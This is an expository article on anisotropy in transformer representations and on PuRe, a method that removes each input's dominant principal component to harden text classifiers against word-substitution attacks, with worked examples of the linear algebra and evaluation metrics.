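# Removing dominant principal components from transformer representations as a defence against adversarial attacks

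## Isotropy, principal components and adversarial attacks on text models

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, represent each piece of a text as a vector, a long list of numbers. In many models these vectors crowd around a few directions instead of spreading over the available space. This crowding is called anisotropy, and its opposite is isotropy. Some researchers argue that anisotropy makes a model easier to fool with small changes to its input, and they propose to find the direction that the vectors share most strongly and subtract it from every vector. Wang and colleagues built such a defence for text classifiers in 2025 and named it PuRe, short for Purified Representation. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) had already used the same operation for a different purpose, to make word vectors better at tasks such as judging whether two words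 are similar.

### From text to vectors

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model used in many of these papers, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Within a layer, self-attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query and a key, takes the dot product of every query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix the tokens' contents. As a result, "bank" has a different vector after the first layer when it appears near "river" than when it appears near "loan". A hidden representation is the vector that a transformer computes for a token, or for a whole text, at a given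 layer.

To classify a text, the model represents all of it as a single vector, commonly the vector of a special first token or the average of all the token vectors. A last set of weights turns that vector into one score per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. BERT is an encoder model, so each token's vector depends on the tokens both before and after it. Decoder models such as GPT-2 work from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it.

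### Covariance, principal components and singular values

Four vectors with two numbers each are enough to show the algebra: (6, 4), (4, 6), (−6, −4) and (−4, −6). Their average is zero. The variance of the first coordinate, its mean squared distance from the average, is 26, and so is the variance of the second. The covariance, which is the mean product of the two coordinates' deviations, is 24. The covariance matrix holds all of this:

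$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 24 \\ 24 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large covariance, 24, means that the two coordinates rise and fall together, so the points lie close to a diagonal line. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. Here the first component runs along the diagonal with variance 50, and the second runs across it with variance 2. The first is a dominant principal component because it accounts for 96% of the total variance.

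Singular values, computed from the raw vectors, give nearly the same information as the variances. The singular value for a component is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors' projections onto it. For these four vectors, the singular values are about 14.1 and 2.8. Squaring them and dividing by four gives the variances, 50 and 2.

They come back only because the average is zero. A second set of vectors, (4, 1), (4, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), forms the corners of a small square centred on (5, 0). If we subtract the centre, the variance is 1 in every direction, so no component stands out. If we leave it in, the singular values are 10.2 and 2, and the first direction, which is the direction of the average, accounts for 96% of the total squared length. Whether the vectors have a dominant component therefore depends on whether we subtract the mean first, and removal methods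 differ on this.

### Two senses of isotropy, three measures

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that are both called isotropy. Angular uniformity means that the vectors point from the origin in many different directions. Variance uniformity means that they vary equally along every dimension. The second is the strict mathematical definition of isotropy, which requires the covariance matrix to be proportional to the identity matrix, with equal variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

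The usual gauge of the angular kind is average cosine similarity. Draw $N$ random pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ and average the cosines of the angles between them:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

A value near 0 goes with evenly spread directions, and a value near 1 means that all the vectors point almost the same way.

Mu and Viswanath used a different quantity, built on what they call the partition function. For a vector $c$ of length one, and a set $V$ of word vectors,

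$$Z(c) = \sum_{v \in V} \exp(c \cdot v), \qquad I = \frac{\min_{c} Z(c)}{\max_{c} Z(c)}$$

If the vectors are spread evenly, $Z$ is about the same whichever way $c$ points, and the ratio $I$ is close to 1. Researchers can't try every direction, so they try only the principal directions of the uncentred vectors. In the expansion of the exponential, the first-order term depends only on the mean of the vectors and the second-order term depends on their singular values, so the ratio mixes the two senses of isotropy.

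IsoScore, which Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, designed as a measure of the variance kind alone, starts by turning the data onto its principal components and listing the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. It then rescales the list to a fixed length, takes its distance from a list of equal values, and maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 1. The formula simplifies to

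$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{k - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $k$ is roughly the number of dimensions in equal use. A cloud that fills five of nine dimensions evenly scores 0.5.

The measures disagree with each other on the two toy sets. The cosines here are averages over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, and the minimum and maximum of $Z$ are taken over all directions.

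| Set of vectors | Average cosine | Partition ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal set | 0 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Diagonal set, every vector divided by ten | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Off-centre square | 0.96 | 0.00005 | 1 |

The diagonal set is perfectly isotropic by average cosine and the square is badly anisotropic, but IsoScore gives the opposite result. The partition ratio is low for both, but it jumps from 0.004 to 0.80 when the diagonal set shrinks without changing shape.

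The same effect occurs in GPT-2, where Rudman and colleagues found coordinates of the mean vector ranging from −32 to 198, large enough to push average cosine towards 1 however the data are spread around that mean. They conclude that average cosine does not measure isotropy. That follows from their definition, but a search model that ranks documents by cosine still uses angles that are affected by the mean. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) showed that IsoScore is too low unless the sample contains many more vectors than the space has dimensions. Small samples from an artificial 768-dimensional cloud with a true score of 0.86 scored far below that value. A single sentence supplies perhaps a few dozen token vectors, so an IsoScore for one input means very little.

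### Large means, dominant components and outlier dimensions

Much of the literature conflates three things that can make a space look lopsided. The first is a large mean vector, as in the off-centre square. The second is a dominant principal component, as in the diagonal set. The third is an outlier dimension, a single coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of the other coordinates.

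Unlike a principal component, an outlier dimension depends on the axes in which the model stores its vectors. In the diagonal set, neither coordinate is an outlier, since both have variance 26. Rotating the set by 45 degrees gives one coordinate variance 50 and the other variance 2. The dominant component still has variance 50, but it now coincides with an outlier dimension.

Real vectors usually have both a nonzero mean and dominant components. Mu and Viswanath studied static word vectors, an older type that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After subtracting the mean, they still found variance concentrated in roughly the first ten of 300 components, so the mean and the dominant components were separate problems in these vectors.

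Outlier dimensions contribute more to anisotropy in transformers. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) could measure how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. It used 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia text and tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the most anisotropic layers of all four models, between one and three coordinates supplied most of the average cosine. In XLNet, the most extreme case, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of it in the tenth and eleventh layers. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. This suggests that the "narrow cone" described in earlier work is largely due to a few coordinates in these models.

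A large but constant coordinate would do little harm to cosine similarity, because it would raise every cosine by a similar amount and the other coordinates would still determine which pairs rank as more similar. A coordinate with a large variance determines the ranking by itself. To distinguish the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The figure was about 99% for static word vectors, but 4.6% for BERT's eleventh layer and 2.8% for XLNet's last layer. For GPT-2's last layer, it was 82% after deleting one coordinate but only 23% after deleting three. These coordinates are therefore both far from zero and highly variable, and cosine similarity in late layers mostly reflects them. However, they were not the coordinates that most influenced the models' predictions.

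### How anisotropy came to light

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with its context. As a baseline, it used the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which was expected to be near 0. The average was clearly positive in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose steeply until two random words had almost perfect similarity in the last layer. Anisotropy generally increased with depth, but BERT's second-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

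Rudman and colleagues later disputed part of this. They found that GPT, GPT-2, BERT and a smaller version of BERT all had IsoScores below 0.18 in every layer, with no marked decline towards the later layers. This meant that the models were even less isotropic than people had thought, and that the trend with depth came from the cosine measure. Their own average cosines, from 250,000 pairs, were also much closer to 0 than earlier ones. They attributed the difference to sampling noise in studies that used as few as 1,000 pairs. Sampling noise can hardly be the whole explanation, because an average over a thousand cosines should be off by a few hundredths at most, and Timkey and van Schijndel used half a million pairs and still measured averages between 0.40 and 0.98 in the transformer layers they singled out. High cosines in these models are real, but how the variance is spread is a separate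 question.

### Proposed causes

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) gave an early explanation. It concerns models that use the same embedding matrix to read words in and to score candidates for the next word. At each training step, the loss function pulls the vector of the correct next word towards the current hidden representation and pushes all other word vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so training pushes its vector away from nearly every hidden representation the model produces, and pushes the vectors of other rare words in much the same way.

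Gao and colleagues made this precise for the limiting case of a word that never occurs in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden representation, the model can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by moving the unused word's vector in that direction. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden representations, the smallest convex region that contains them all, excludes the origin, and argued that layer normalisation makes this very likely. For words that are merely rare, they showed that the best position for the vector is close to the limiting one, so the vectors of rare words end up near each other. Because most words in a vocabulary are rare, most word vectors end up in a cone.

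As a remedy they added a penalty on the cosines between word vectors, which raised translation quality by about one BLEU point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty is not enough, because the vectors can still collapse under certain conditions. The larger gap is that the theory concerns the embedding matrix and does not directly cover the hidden representations in later layers, where the attack defences operate.

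Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the word-frequency account on models to which it should not apply. Models that read characters or bytes have no long tail of rare tokens, yet all those they examined had a high average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and the ones that worked purely with characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic than the rest. Speech transformers had an average of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were also anisotropic, but most image networks that use convolution instead of attention were not.

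Their own proposed cause is self-attention. They took a single untrained transformer block, randomly initialised as in BERT, and fed it random token sequences with one common vector added. The outputs were always slightly more alike than the inputs, and as the common vector grew, attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. Checkpoints from the training of a BERT model showed a matching pattern. The average query and the average key drifted until they pointed in either the same direction or opposite ones, which makes their dot products larger in magnitude and lets attention concentrate. On this view, training requires concentrated attention, and a shared drift is an easy way to produce it.

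The word "inherent" is too strong for this evidence. MiT, one of the image transformers in the same study, had an isotropic space. Machina and Mercer replied in the same year with *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, which identified the larger models of the Pythia family, a set of openly published decoder models, as isotropic. Self-attention is also not necessary for anisotropy, since Ethayarajh found it in ELMo, a recurrent network without self-attention. Sharp attention appears to be one of several causes of anisotropy.

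The most recent account, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), considers the order in which a model learns. It starts from the observation that the embeddings of frequent tokens settle early and then barely move. In the decoder models tracked, the more frequent a token was, the less its embedding varied around its average position over the rest of training (a correlation of about −0.5). In the two sizes of EuroBERT, an encoder, the correlation was weak or absent (−0.2 and 0.1).

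If representations lie near a smoothly curved surface, a point at a small distance $t$ from a token's usual position is displaced by about $t$ along the tangent plane at that position, but by only about $t^2$ at right angles to it. The training update for a layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so the weights applied to the tangent directions receive updates larger by a factor of order $1/t$. The layer comes to rely on those directions, later updates favour them again, and the imbalance grows. This effect comes mainly from frequent tokens, because their $t$ is small.

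Bernas and colleagues tested ten models, using the main principal components of early activations to approximate the flat directions. They compared the training signal in these directions with the signal in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. Early in training, the flat directions often carried at least ten times as much signal per dimension, but the difference later shrank. Removing these directions also usually left the remaining signal more isotropic. The first test is less demanding than it looks, because an update is built by multiplying error signals by activations. The directions in which activations vary most will therefore tend to receive the most signal, whether or not there is an underlying curved surface. The analysis also holds only locally and for early training, as the paper acknowledges. Still, it changes how anisotropy might be interpreted. Bernas and colleagues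 suggest that it may be a useful compression of language into a few directions, in which case deleting the strongest of them would remove useful information.

### Adversarial attacks and how to score them

An adversarial attack on a text classifier tries to make it mislabel an input by changing the input slightly, in ways that should not matter to a human reader. The most common kind replaces words. For example, a classifier might label the film review "a charming film with a clever script" positive with 97% confidence. The attacker deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence falls. If "charming" and "clever" matter most, the attacker tries near-synonyms of "charming", keeps the one that lowers the confidence furthest, perhaps "quaint", and then does the same for "clever". The attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered review, such as "a quaint film with a crafty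 script", negative.

This needs access only to the model's confidence scores, not its weights. Attack programs usually filter out swaps that change the part of speech, or that a separate model judges to change the sentence's meaning too much. These filters miss some changes in meaning. "Crafty", for instance, does not mean quite the same as "clever", and some successful attacks have changed what the text says.

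Three numbers summarise the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has had a go at each of them. The performance drop rate expresses the loss as a share of clean accuracy:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

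A model whose accuracy falls from 92% to 46% under attack has a drop rate of 50%. The APDR is the average drop rate over several different attacks. Except for accuracy without an attack, these figures depend on the attack, its limits and what the attacker knows. Accuracy under attack falls when the attacker can make more swaps or queries. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can succeed where a standard attack program fails.

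The drop rate is a ratio, so a model with a lower drop rate is not always more accurate under attack. A second model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 44% has a drop rate of 45%, lower than the first model's 50%, but it labels fewer inputs correctly both with and without an attacker.

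## How dominant components are removed

Every version of component removal subtracts the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one in that direction, then $x \cdot v$ measures how far a vector $x$ extends along it, and $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$ is $x$ without that part. The methods differ mainly in which vectors they compute the direction from and in whether they subtract the mean first. These choices determine how much of a text's content remains in the representation.

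### One direction for a whole corpus

PuRe builds on a method for making sentence embeddings, single vectors that stand for the meaning of a whole sentence. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, began with the average of a sentence's static word vectors and gave each word $w$ the weight $a/(a + p(w))$, where $p(w)$ is the word's share of a large body of text and $a$ is a constant. With $a = 0.001$, "the", at about 5% of English text, gets a weight of 0.02, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 gets 0.99. They then stacked the weighted averages of many sentences into a matrix, found its top singular direction $u$ without subtracting the mean, and removed each sentence's projection onto it:

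$$v_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w \in s}\frac{a}{a + p(w)}\,v_w, \qquad v_s \leftarrow v_s - (u \cdot v_s)\,u$$

Their justification is a probabilistic model of how text arises. Each sentence has a hidden topic vector $c_s$, and a word becomes exponentially more likely as its own vector aligns with the topic. Taken literally, the model would make "and" rare in most sentences, so Arora and colleagues added two corrections:

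$$P(w \mid s) = \alpha\, p(w) + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_s \cdot v_w)}{Z}, \qquad \tilde{c}_s = \beta c_0 + (1 - \beta)\, c_s$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The term $\alpha\, p(w)$ lets any word appear out of context and leads to the weights above. The vector $c_0$ is common to all sentences and raises the probability of words that appear whatever the topic. The top direction of the sentence vectors estimates $c_0$, so removing it should leave the topic. In practice that direction mostly reflected grammar and very frequent words. The method improved scores on sentence-similarity tests by about 10% to 30% and beat trained recurrent networks.

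The direction $u$ depends on the dataset. For a set of news headlines it captures what headlines have in common, and for tweets what tweets have in common. Mu and Viswanath wanted a correction for the language as a whole, so they computed theirs from the word vectors of an entire vocabulary. They subtracted the mean $\mu$ from every vector, found the principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the centred vectors, and removed the first $D$:

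$$\tilde{v}(w) = v(w) - \mu, \qquad v'(w) = \tilde{v}(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(u_i \cdot v(w)\right)u_i$$

The sum uses the original vector $v(w)$ rather than the centred one, so every word keeps the same small offset along each removed direction, and the variance along that direction is still zero. As a rule of thumb, "All-but-the-Top" sets $D$ to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, it removes three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, two widely used sets of word vectors.

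Removing the strongest components is the reverse of ordinary noise reduction, which keeps them and discards the weakest. Mu and Viswanath removed them because, they argued, the strongest components carry little information about meaning. When they plotted words along the top two components, the words were largely arranged by frequency. Removal also made the vectors more isotropic, raising their partition ratio from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

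They tested word similarity by ranking pairs of words by cosine and correlating the ranking with human judgements. Across seven datasets and both sets of vectors (word2vec and GloVe), the correlation (times 100) rose by 1.7 points on average. Word2vec improved on all seven datasets, though on one by only 0.15. GloVe improved more, and its largest gain was on a dataset of rare words (46.4 to 52.0), which fits the idea that the removed directions encode frequency. GloVe's score fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on the smallest dataset, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all seven. For sentence similarity, where each sentence was represented by the average of its word vectors, the average gain was 4% over 21 datasets. Analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" barely improved (0.4%), probably because solving them means subtracting one word vector from another,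 which already cancels much of what the words share.

Most of these tests compare vectors directly by cosine similarity, which a shared direction clearly distorts. A trained classifier can learn to ignore an unhelpful direction, so removing it should help less. Even so, when Mu and Viswanath fed the processed vectors to four kinds of neural text classifier, accuracy improved in 34 of 40 comparisons.

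### A new direction for every input

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, moved the operation inside a transformer and applied it to one text at a time. For a text of $n$ tokens, the final layer of the model produces a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. A 20-token sentence in BERT-base gives a matrix of 20 by 768. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as a sum of simple layers, in order of decreasing strength, and PuRe deletes the first:

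$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad X' = X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top = \sum_{i=2}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the $d$-dimensional space, each $u_i$ lists how strongly the tokens extend along it, and $\sigma_i$ is the corresponding singular value. PuRe does not centre the token representations, so it removes the direction along which their projections have the largest total squared length, which need not be the direction of greatest variance.

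The purified token vectors then pass through parameter-free self-attention. *Simple Parameter-free Self-attention Approximation* (Zhai, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a substitute for ordinary self-attention that needs less computation. It has no learned matrices, so the token vectors alone determine how their contents mix, and its computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically. PuRe scales its effect by a fixed factor of 1.5. Mean pooling then averages the token vectors, and the model classifies the result as usual.

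Wang and colleagues applied PuRe while fine-tuning each model. They trained for four epochs (passes through the training data) on ordinary examples, without attacked texts, using a standard optimiser and the usual classification loss. PuRe adds no weights, but the model's existing weights adjust to the deletion. For each new text, the trained model computes a new $v_1$ from that text's tokens, so an attacker who swaps a word also changes, at least slightly, the direction the model deletes. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the complete defence reduced BERT-base's APDR from 81.7% to 58.4%.

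Unlike the earlier methods, PuRe requires fine-tuning, and therefore access to the model's weights and gradients. This rules out models that a company offers only through an online interface. All-but-the-Top, by contrast, needs only a file of word vectors and a few lines of code.

### Finding the direction quickly

Decomposing every input exactly is slow. On MRPC, a set of paired news sentences with the longest inputs among the classification datasets, PuRe with an exact SVD took 1.9 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.5 times as long to run. A randomised SVD cut the figures to 1.2 and 1.1. Wang and colleagues used the scheme that Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, set out:

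1. Fill a matrix $\Omega$ of size $d \times r$ with random numbers from a normal distribution. PuRe uses $r = 8$.
2. Compute $X\Omega$. Each of its eight columns is a random mixture of the columns of $X$, and the strongest directions of $X$ contribute most to it.
3. Replace those columns with perpendicular ones of length one that span the same space, and call the result $Q$. If the sampling has worked, $X \approx QQ^\top X$.
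4. Decompose the smaller matrix $B = Q^\top X$, which has only eight rows, exactly. Its top right singular vector approximates $v_1$.

PuRe makes step 2 more accurate by repeatedly multiplying by $X^\top$ and $X$, a technique called subspace iteration. Each round magnifies a strong direction relative to a weak one by the ratio of their squared singular values. For example, a text with the three token vectors (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 1) has the exact top direction (0.996, 0.091). Starting from the arbitrary vector (1, 1), one multiplication by $X^\top X$ gives (62, 8) and a second gives (3574, 334), which already points along (0.996, 0.093).

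According to *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016), randomized decomposition works only if the matrix has some low-rank structure, meaning that a few directions carry most of its content. A text with a dominant component meets this condition, so the random numbers should hardly affect $v_1$, and two runs on the same input should delete almost the same component.

### Training through the decomposition

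Fine-tuning works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each number would alter it. The removal step complicates this because $X$ enters it twice, once as the matrix to be cleaned and once as the source of $v_1$. A small change $dX$ alters the output by

$$dX' = dX\,(I - v_1v_1^\top) - X\left(dv_1\,v_1^\top + v_1\,dv_1^\top\right)$$

The first part passes the training signal back with its component along $v_1$ deleted. If $v_1$ stayed fixed, moving a token along it would change nothing downstream, so the model would get no signal to do so. The second part accounts for the turning of $v_1$ itself:

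$$dv_1 = \sum_{j \geq 2}\frac{v_j^\top\, d(X^\top X)\, v_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_j}\,v_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \sigma_j^2$$

If the top two values are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the gradient becomes very large. This happens because, when two directions are almost equally strong, a tiny change in one token can swap their order, and $v_1$ switches from one direction to the other.

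In image networks this problem can stop training altogether. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Differentiable SVD*, trained networks containing a step that needs every eigenvector of a covariance matrix. More than half the runs failed when the matrix was 4 by 4, and all of them failed at larger sizes. Their remedy was to expand $1/(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)$ as

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i} + \left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}\right)^2 + \cdots\right)$$

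and stop after a fixed number of terms, which keeps the result finite even in an exact tie. *Differentiable SVD based on Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) objects that this alters the gradient at every step to guard against an event that happens only occasionally. A tie leaves the equations for the gradient with many solutions, and its alternative is to choose the smallest one. Singular values near zero cause a related failure, which *Embedding Graphs on Grassmann Manifold* (2022) avoids by using a tiny constant, typically $10^{-12}$, to keep them away from zero.

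PuRe is an easier case because it uses only $v_1$, so only the gaps between $\lambda_1$ and the rest matter. In the three-token text that gap is 55, and the gradient is well behaved. The randomised version also leaves at most eight singular values that could coincide. Software that computes the gradient of a complete SVD could still divide zero by zero if two minor components tie, and Wang and colleagues describe no safeguard. The gap between $\lambda_1$ and the rest could also narrow during training if the model learns to rely less on its top direction.

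### A worked example

For the tokens (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 1),

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 57 & 5 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 57.46 and 2.54. The top direction, (0.996, 0.091), therefore holds 96% of the total squared length. Removing it gives:

| | Before | Extent along $v_1$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (4, 1) | 4.07 | (−0.058, 0.627) |
| Second token | (4, −1) | 3.89 | (0.124, −1.356) |
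| Third token | (5, 1) | 5.07 | (−0.049, 0.536) |
| Mean | (4.33, 0.33) | 4.35 | (0.006, −0.064) |

After removal, the individual tokens keep some length, but their mean, which mean pooling would output, loses more than 98% of its length. This happens because the top uncentred direction lies within one degree of the mean. Of the tokens' total squared length of 60, 56.7 comes from the mean (three times its squared length) and 3.3 from the tokens' scatter around it. When the mean accounts for that much of the total, the top direction must point almost along it.

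The cancellation follows from an exact identity. After removal, the token vectors sum to zero when each is weighted by the coefficient along $v_1$ that it had before removal. Mean pooling weights all tokens equally, so the pooled vector would be exactly zero if these coefficients were equal. Here they are 4.07, 3.89 and 5.07, and what remains in the pooled vector comes entirely from the differences between them. The attention step between removal and pooling can disturb the cancellation because it mixes the tokens unequally.

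Centring the tokens before finding the dominant direction would greatly change the result. The direction of greatest variance around the mean is (0.29, 0.96), about 68 degrees from $v_1$. Removing it from the original tokens would leave a mean of (3.88, −1.17), which keeps 93% of the original mean's length. Applying All-but-the-Top literally within each text would not work, because subtracting each text's own mean would make every pooled vector zero, apart from any offset that the removal formula adds back.

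A second text, with tokens (1, 4), (−1, 4) and (1, 5), shows how corpus-level and instance-level removal differ. Its mean is (0.33, 4.33), which is 5.66 from the first text's mean. Corpus-level removal, applied to the two means, deletes the direction they share, (0.71, 0.71), and leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which are still 5.66 apart. Instance-level removal deletes a different direction from each text. This removes much of what distinguishes the texts as well as what they have in common, and leaves two vectors close to zero and only 0.10 apart.

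Real models should be less extreme because they have hundreds of dimensions outside $v_1$ in which to store information, and fine-tuning with the module in place encourages them to use those dimensions. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the tokens within a sentence align, on a scale where 1 means that they all point the same way. The score was 0.794 in the final layer of an ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.592 for the vectors entering the module in a model trained with PuRe. If tokens have similar lengths, the top direction must hold a share of the squared length at least equal to the square of this score, so at least 63% in the ordinary model and 35% in the PuRe model. The PuRe model evidently adapts, but the module still removes a large part of its final-layer representation.

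Vectors leaving the module scored 0.895, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a richer sentence representation. Removal alone should have lowered the score, because it leaves the tokens balanced around zero. The high score more likely comes from the attention step, which mixes the tokens and so makes them more alike.

### Whitening and training penalties

Whitening is the operation that would produce isotropy in the strict sense. It subtracts the mean and divides the extent along each principal component by the square root of the variance there, so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity. As Wang, Dang and colleagues set out, the transformation can leave the data in the rotated axes of the components or turn them back to their original orientation:

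$$x' = \Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top(x - \mu) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = V\Lambda^{-1/2}V^\top(x - \mu)$$

where the columns of $V$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances.

The second form maps the diagonal set (6, 4), (4, 6), (−6, −4) and (−4, −6) to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The variances along the two principal components were 50 and 2. The variance is now 1 in every direction, and the four points remain distinct. Removing the top component instead sends (6, 4) and (−4, −6) to (1, −1) and the other two points to (−1, 1), which leaves variances of 0 and 2.

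Removal sets one variance to zero and leaves the others as they were. Whether the space becomes more even depends on those others, as IsoScore shows for three made-up lists of variances:

| Variances | IsoScore before | After removing the top component | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| 50, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50, 20, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1 |

Removing the top component works well when it has far more variance than the rest and the rest have similar variance. If the second-largest component is also large, removing the first only makes the second dominant. Losing one dimension matters little in a model with 768, but Mu and Viswanath found that the variance of their word vectors was concentrated in roughly ten components, so removing one of those would leave only about nine.

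Removal does better at making angles uniform. Removing the top uncentred direction from the off-centre square with corners (4, 1), (4, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1) lowers its average cosine from 0.96 to 0, but it also flattens the square into a line, so the IsoScore falls from 1 to 0. PuRe's operation therefore targets angular uniformity, and calling its result "isotropic" is misleading unless the kind of isotropy is specified.

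Whitening magnifies the weakest directions most, including any that contain only noise. It also can't be applied to a single short text without modification, because thirty tokens in a 768-dimensional space leave at least 739 directions with no variance, and whitening would divide by zero in each of them. An instance-level method can delete a direction from such a text's token vectors, but it can't make them strictly isotropic.

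A training penalty adds a measure of unevenness to the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with the cosines between word vectors. Training builds the change into the model's weights, so the finished model needs no extra step and no direction has to be removed completely. PuRe may work partly in the same way. Wang and colleagues' cosine-based estimate of anisotropy was already low for the ordinary fine-tuned model, at 0.129. In the model trained with PuRe, it was 0.002 for vectors entering the module and 0.008 for vectors leaving it. By that measure, the vectors were already more evenly spread before the module removed anything, because the weights had adapted during training.

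## The theoretical case that uneven representations are fragile, and the case against

The argument for removing dominant components has three premises, which Wang and colleagues offered as hypotheses about why PuRe should work. The first is that these components mostly hold content that texts share and that is of little use for predicting the label. The second is that attackers can push representations along these components. The third is that a classifier has steadier decision boundaries without them.

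The evidence for the claim about common content comes mainly from static word vectors, whose strongest components largely track word frequency. Wang and colleagues infer that most of what a dominant component holds is useless for classification, and they attribute PuRe's small loss of clean accuracy to removing the useful remainder. An attacker might exploit these components by swapping words for rarer synonyms. Replacing "charming" with "quaint", for example, could shift a review's representation along a frequency direction while hardly changing its meaning. Attacks look for the smallest change that carries an input across a decision boundary, and Wang and colleagues expect a more even space to have fewer "weak spots" where a small change is enough.

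### Distance to a linear boundary

The last step of a text classifier is usually linear, so elementary geometry is enough to check whether these premises are consistent. The following illustrative calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from the literature.

A classifier with two labels turns a representation $h$ into a score $w \cdot h + b$ and chooses the label by the sign of the score. The boundary lies where the score is zero. Removing a direction $v$ of length one means multiplying $h$ by $P = I - vv^\top$. Because $w \cdot Ph$ equals $Pw \cdot h$, removal in effect shortens the weight vector, and the distance from $h$ to the boundary changes as follows:

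$$\frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\|w\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|w \cdot Ph + b|}{\|Pw\|}$$

The distance grows only if the score shrinks by a smaller factor than the weight vector does. Suppose that $h = (10, 1)$ and that removal deletes the first axis. The outcome depends on what the first coordinate does:

| First coordinate | $w$ | $b$ before and after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
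| Same in every text, but the classifier gives it weight | (1, 1) | −10, 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Same in every text, and the classifier ignores it | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helps to identify the label | (0.1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1.99 | 1 |

The top row matches PuRe's premises. The bias $b$ also has to change, because its old value of −10 cancelled the constant 10. With the old bias, the score after removal would be −9 and the label would be wrong. PuRe can avoid this because the model trains with the removal in place.

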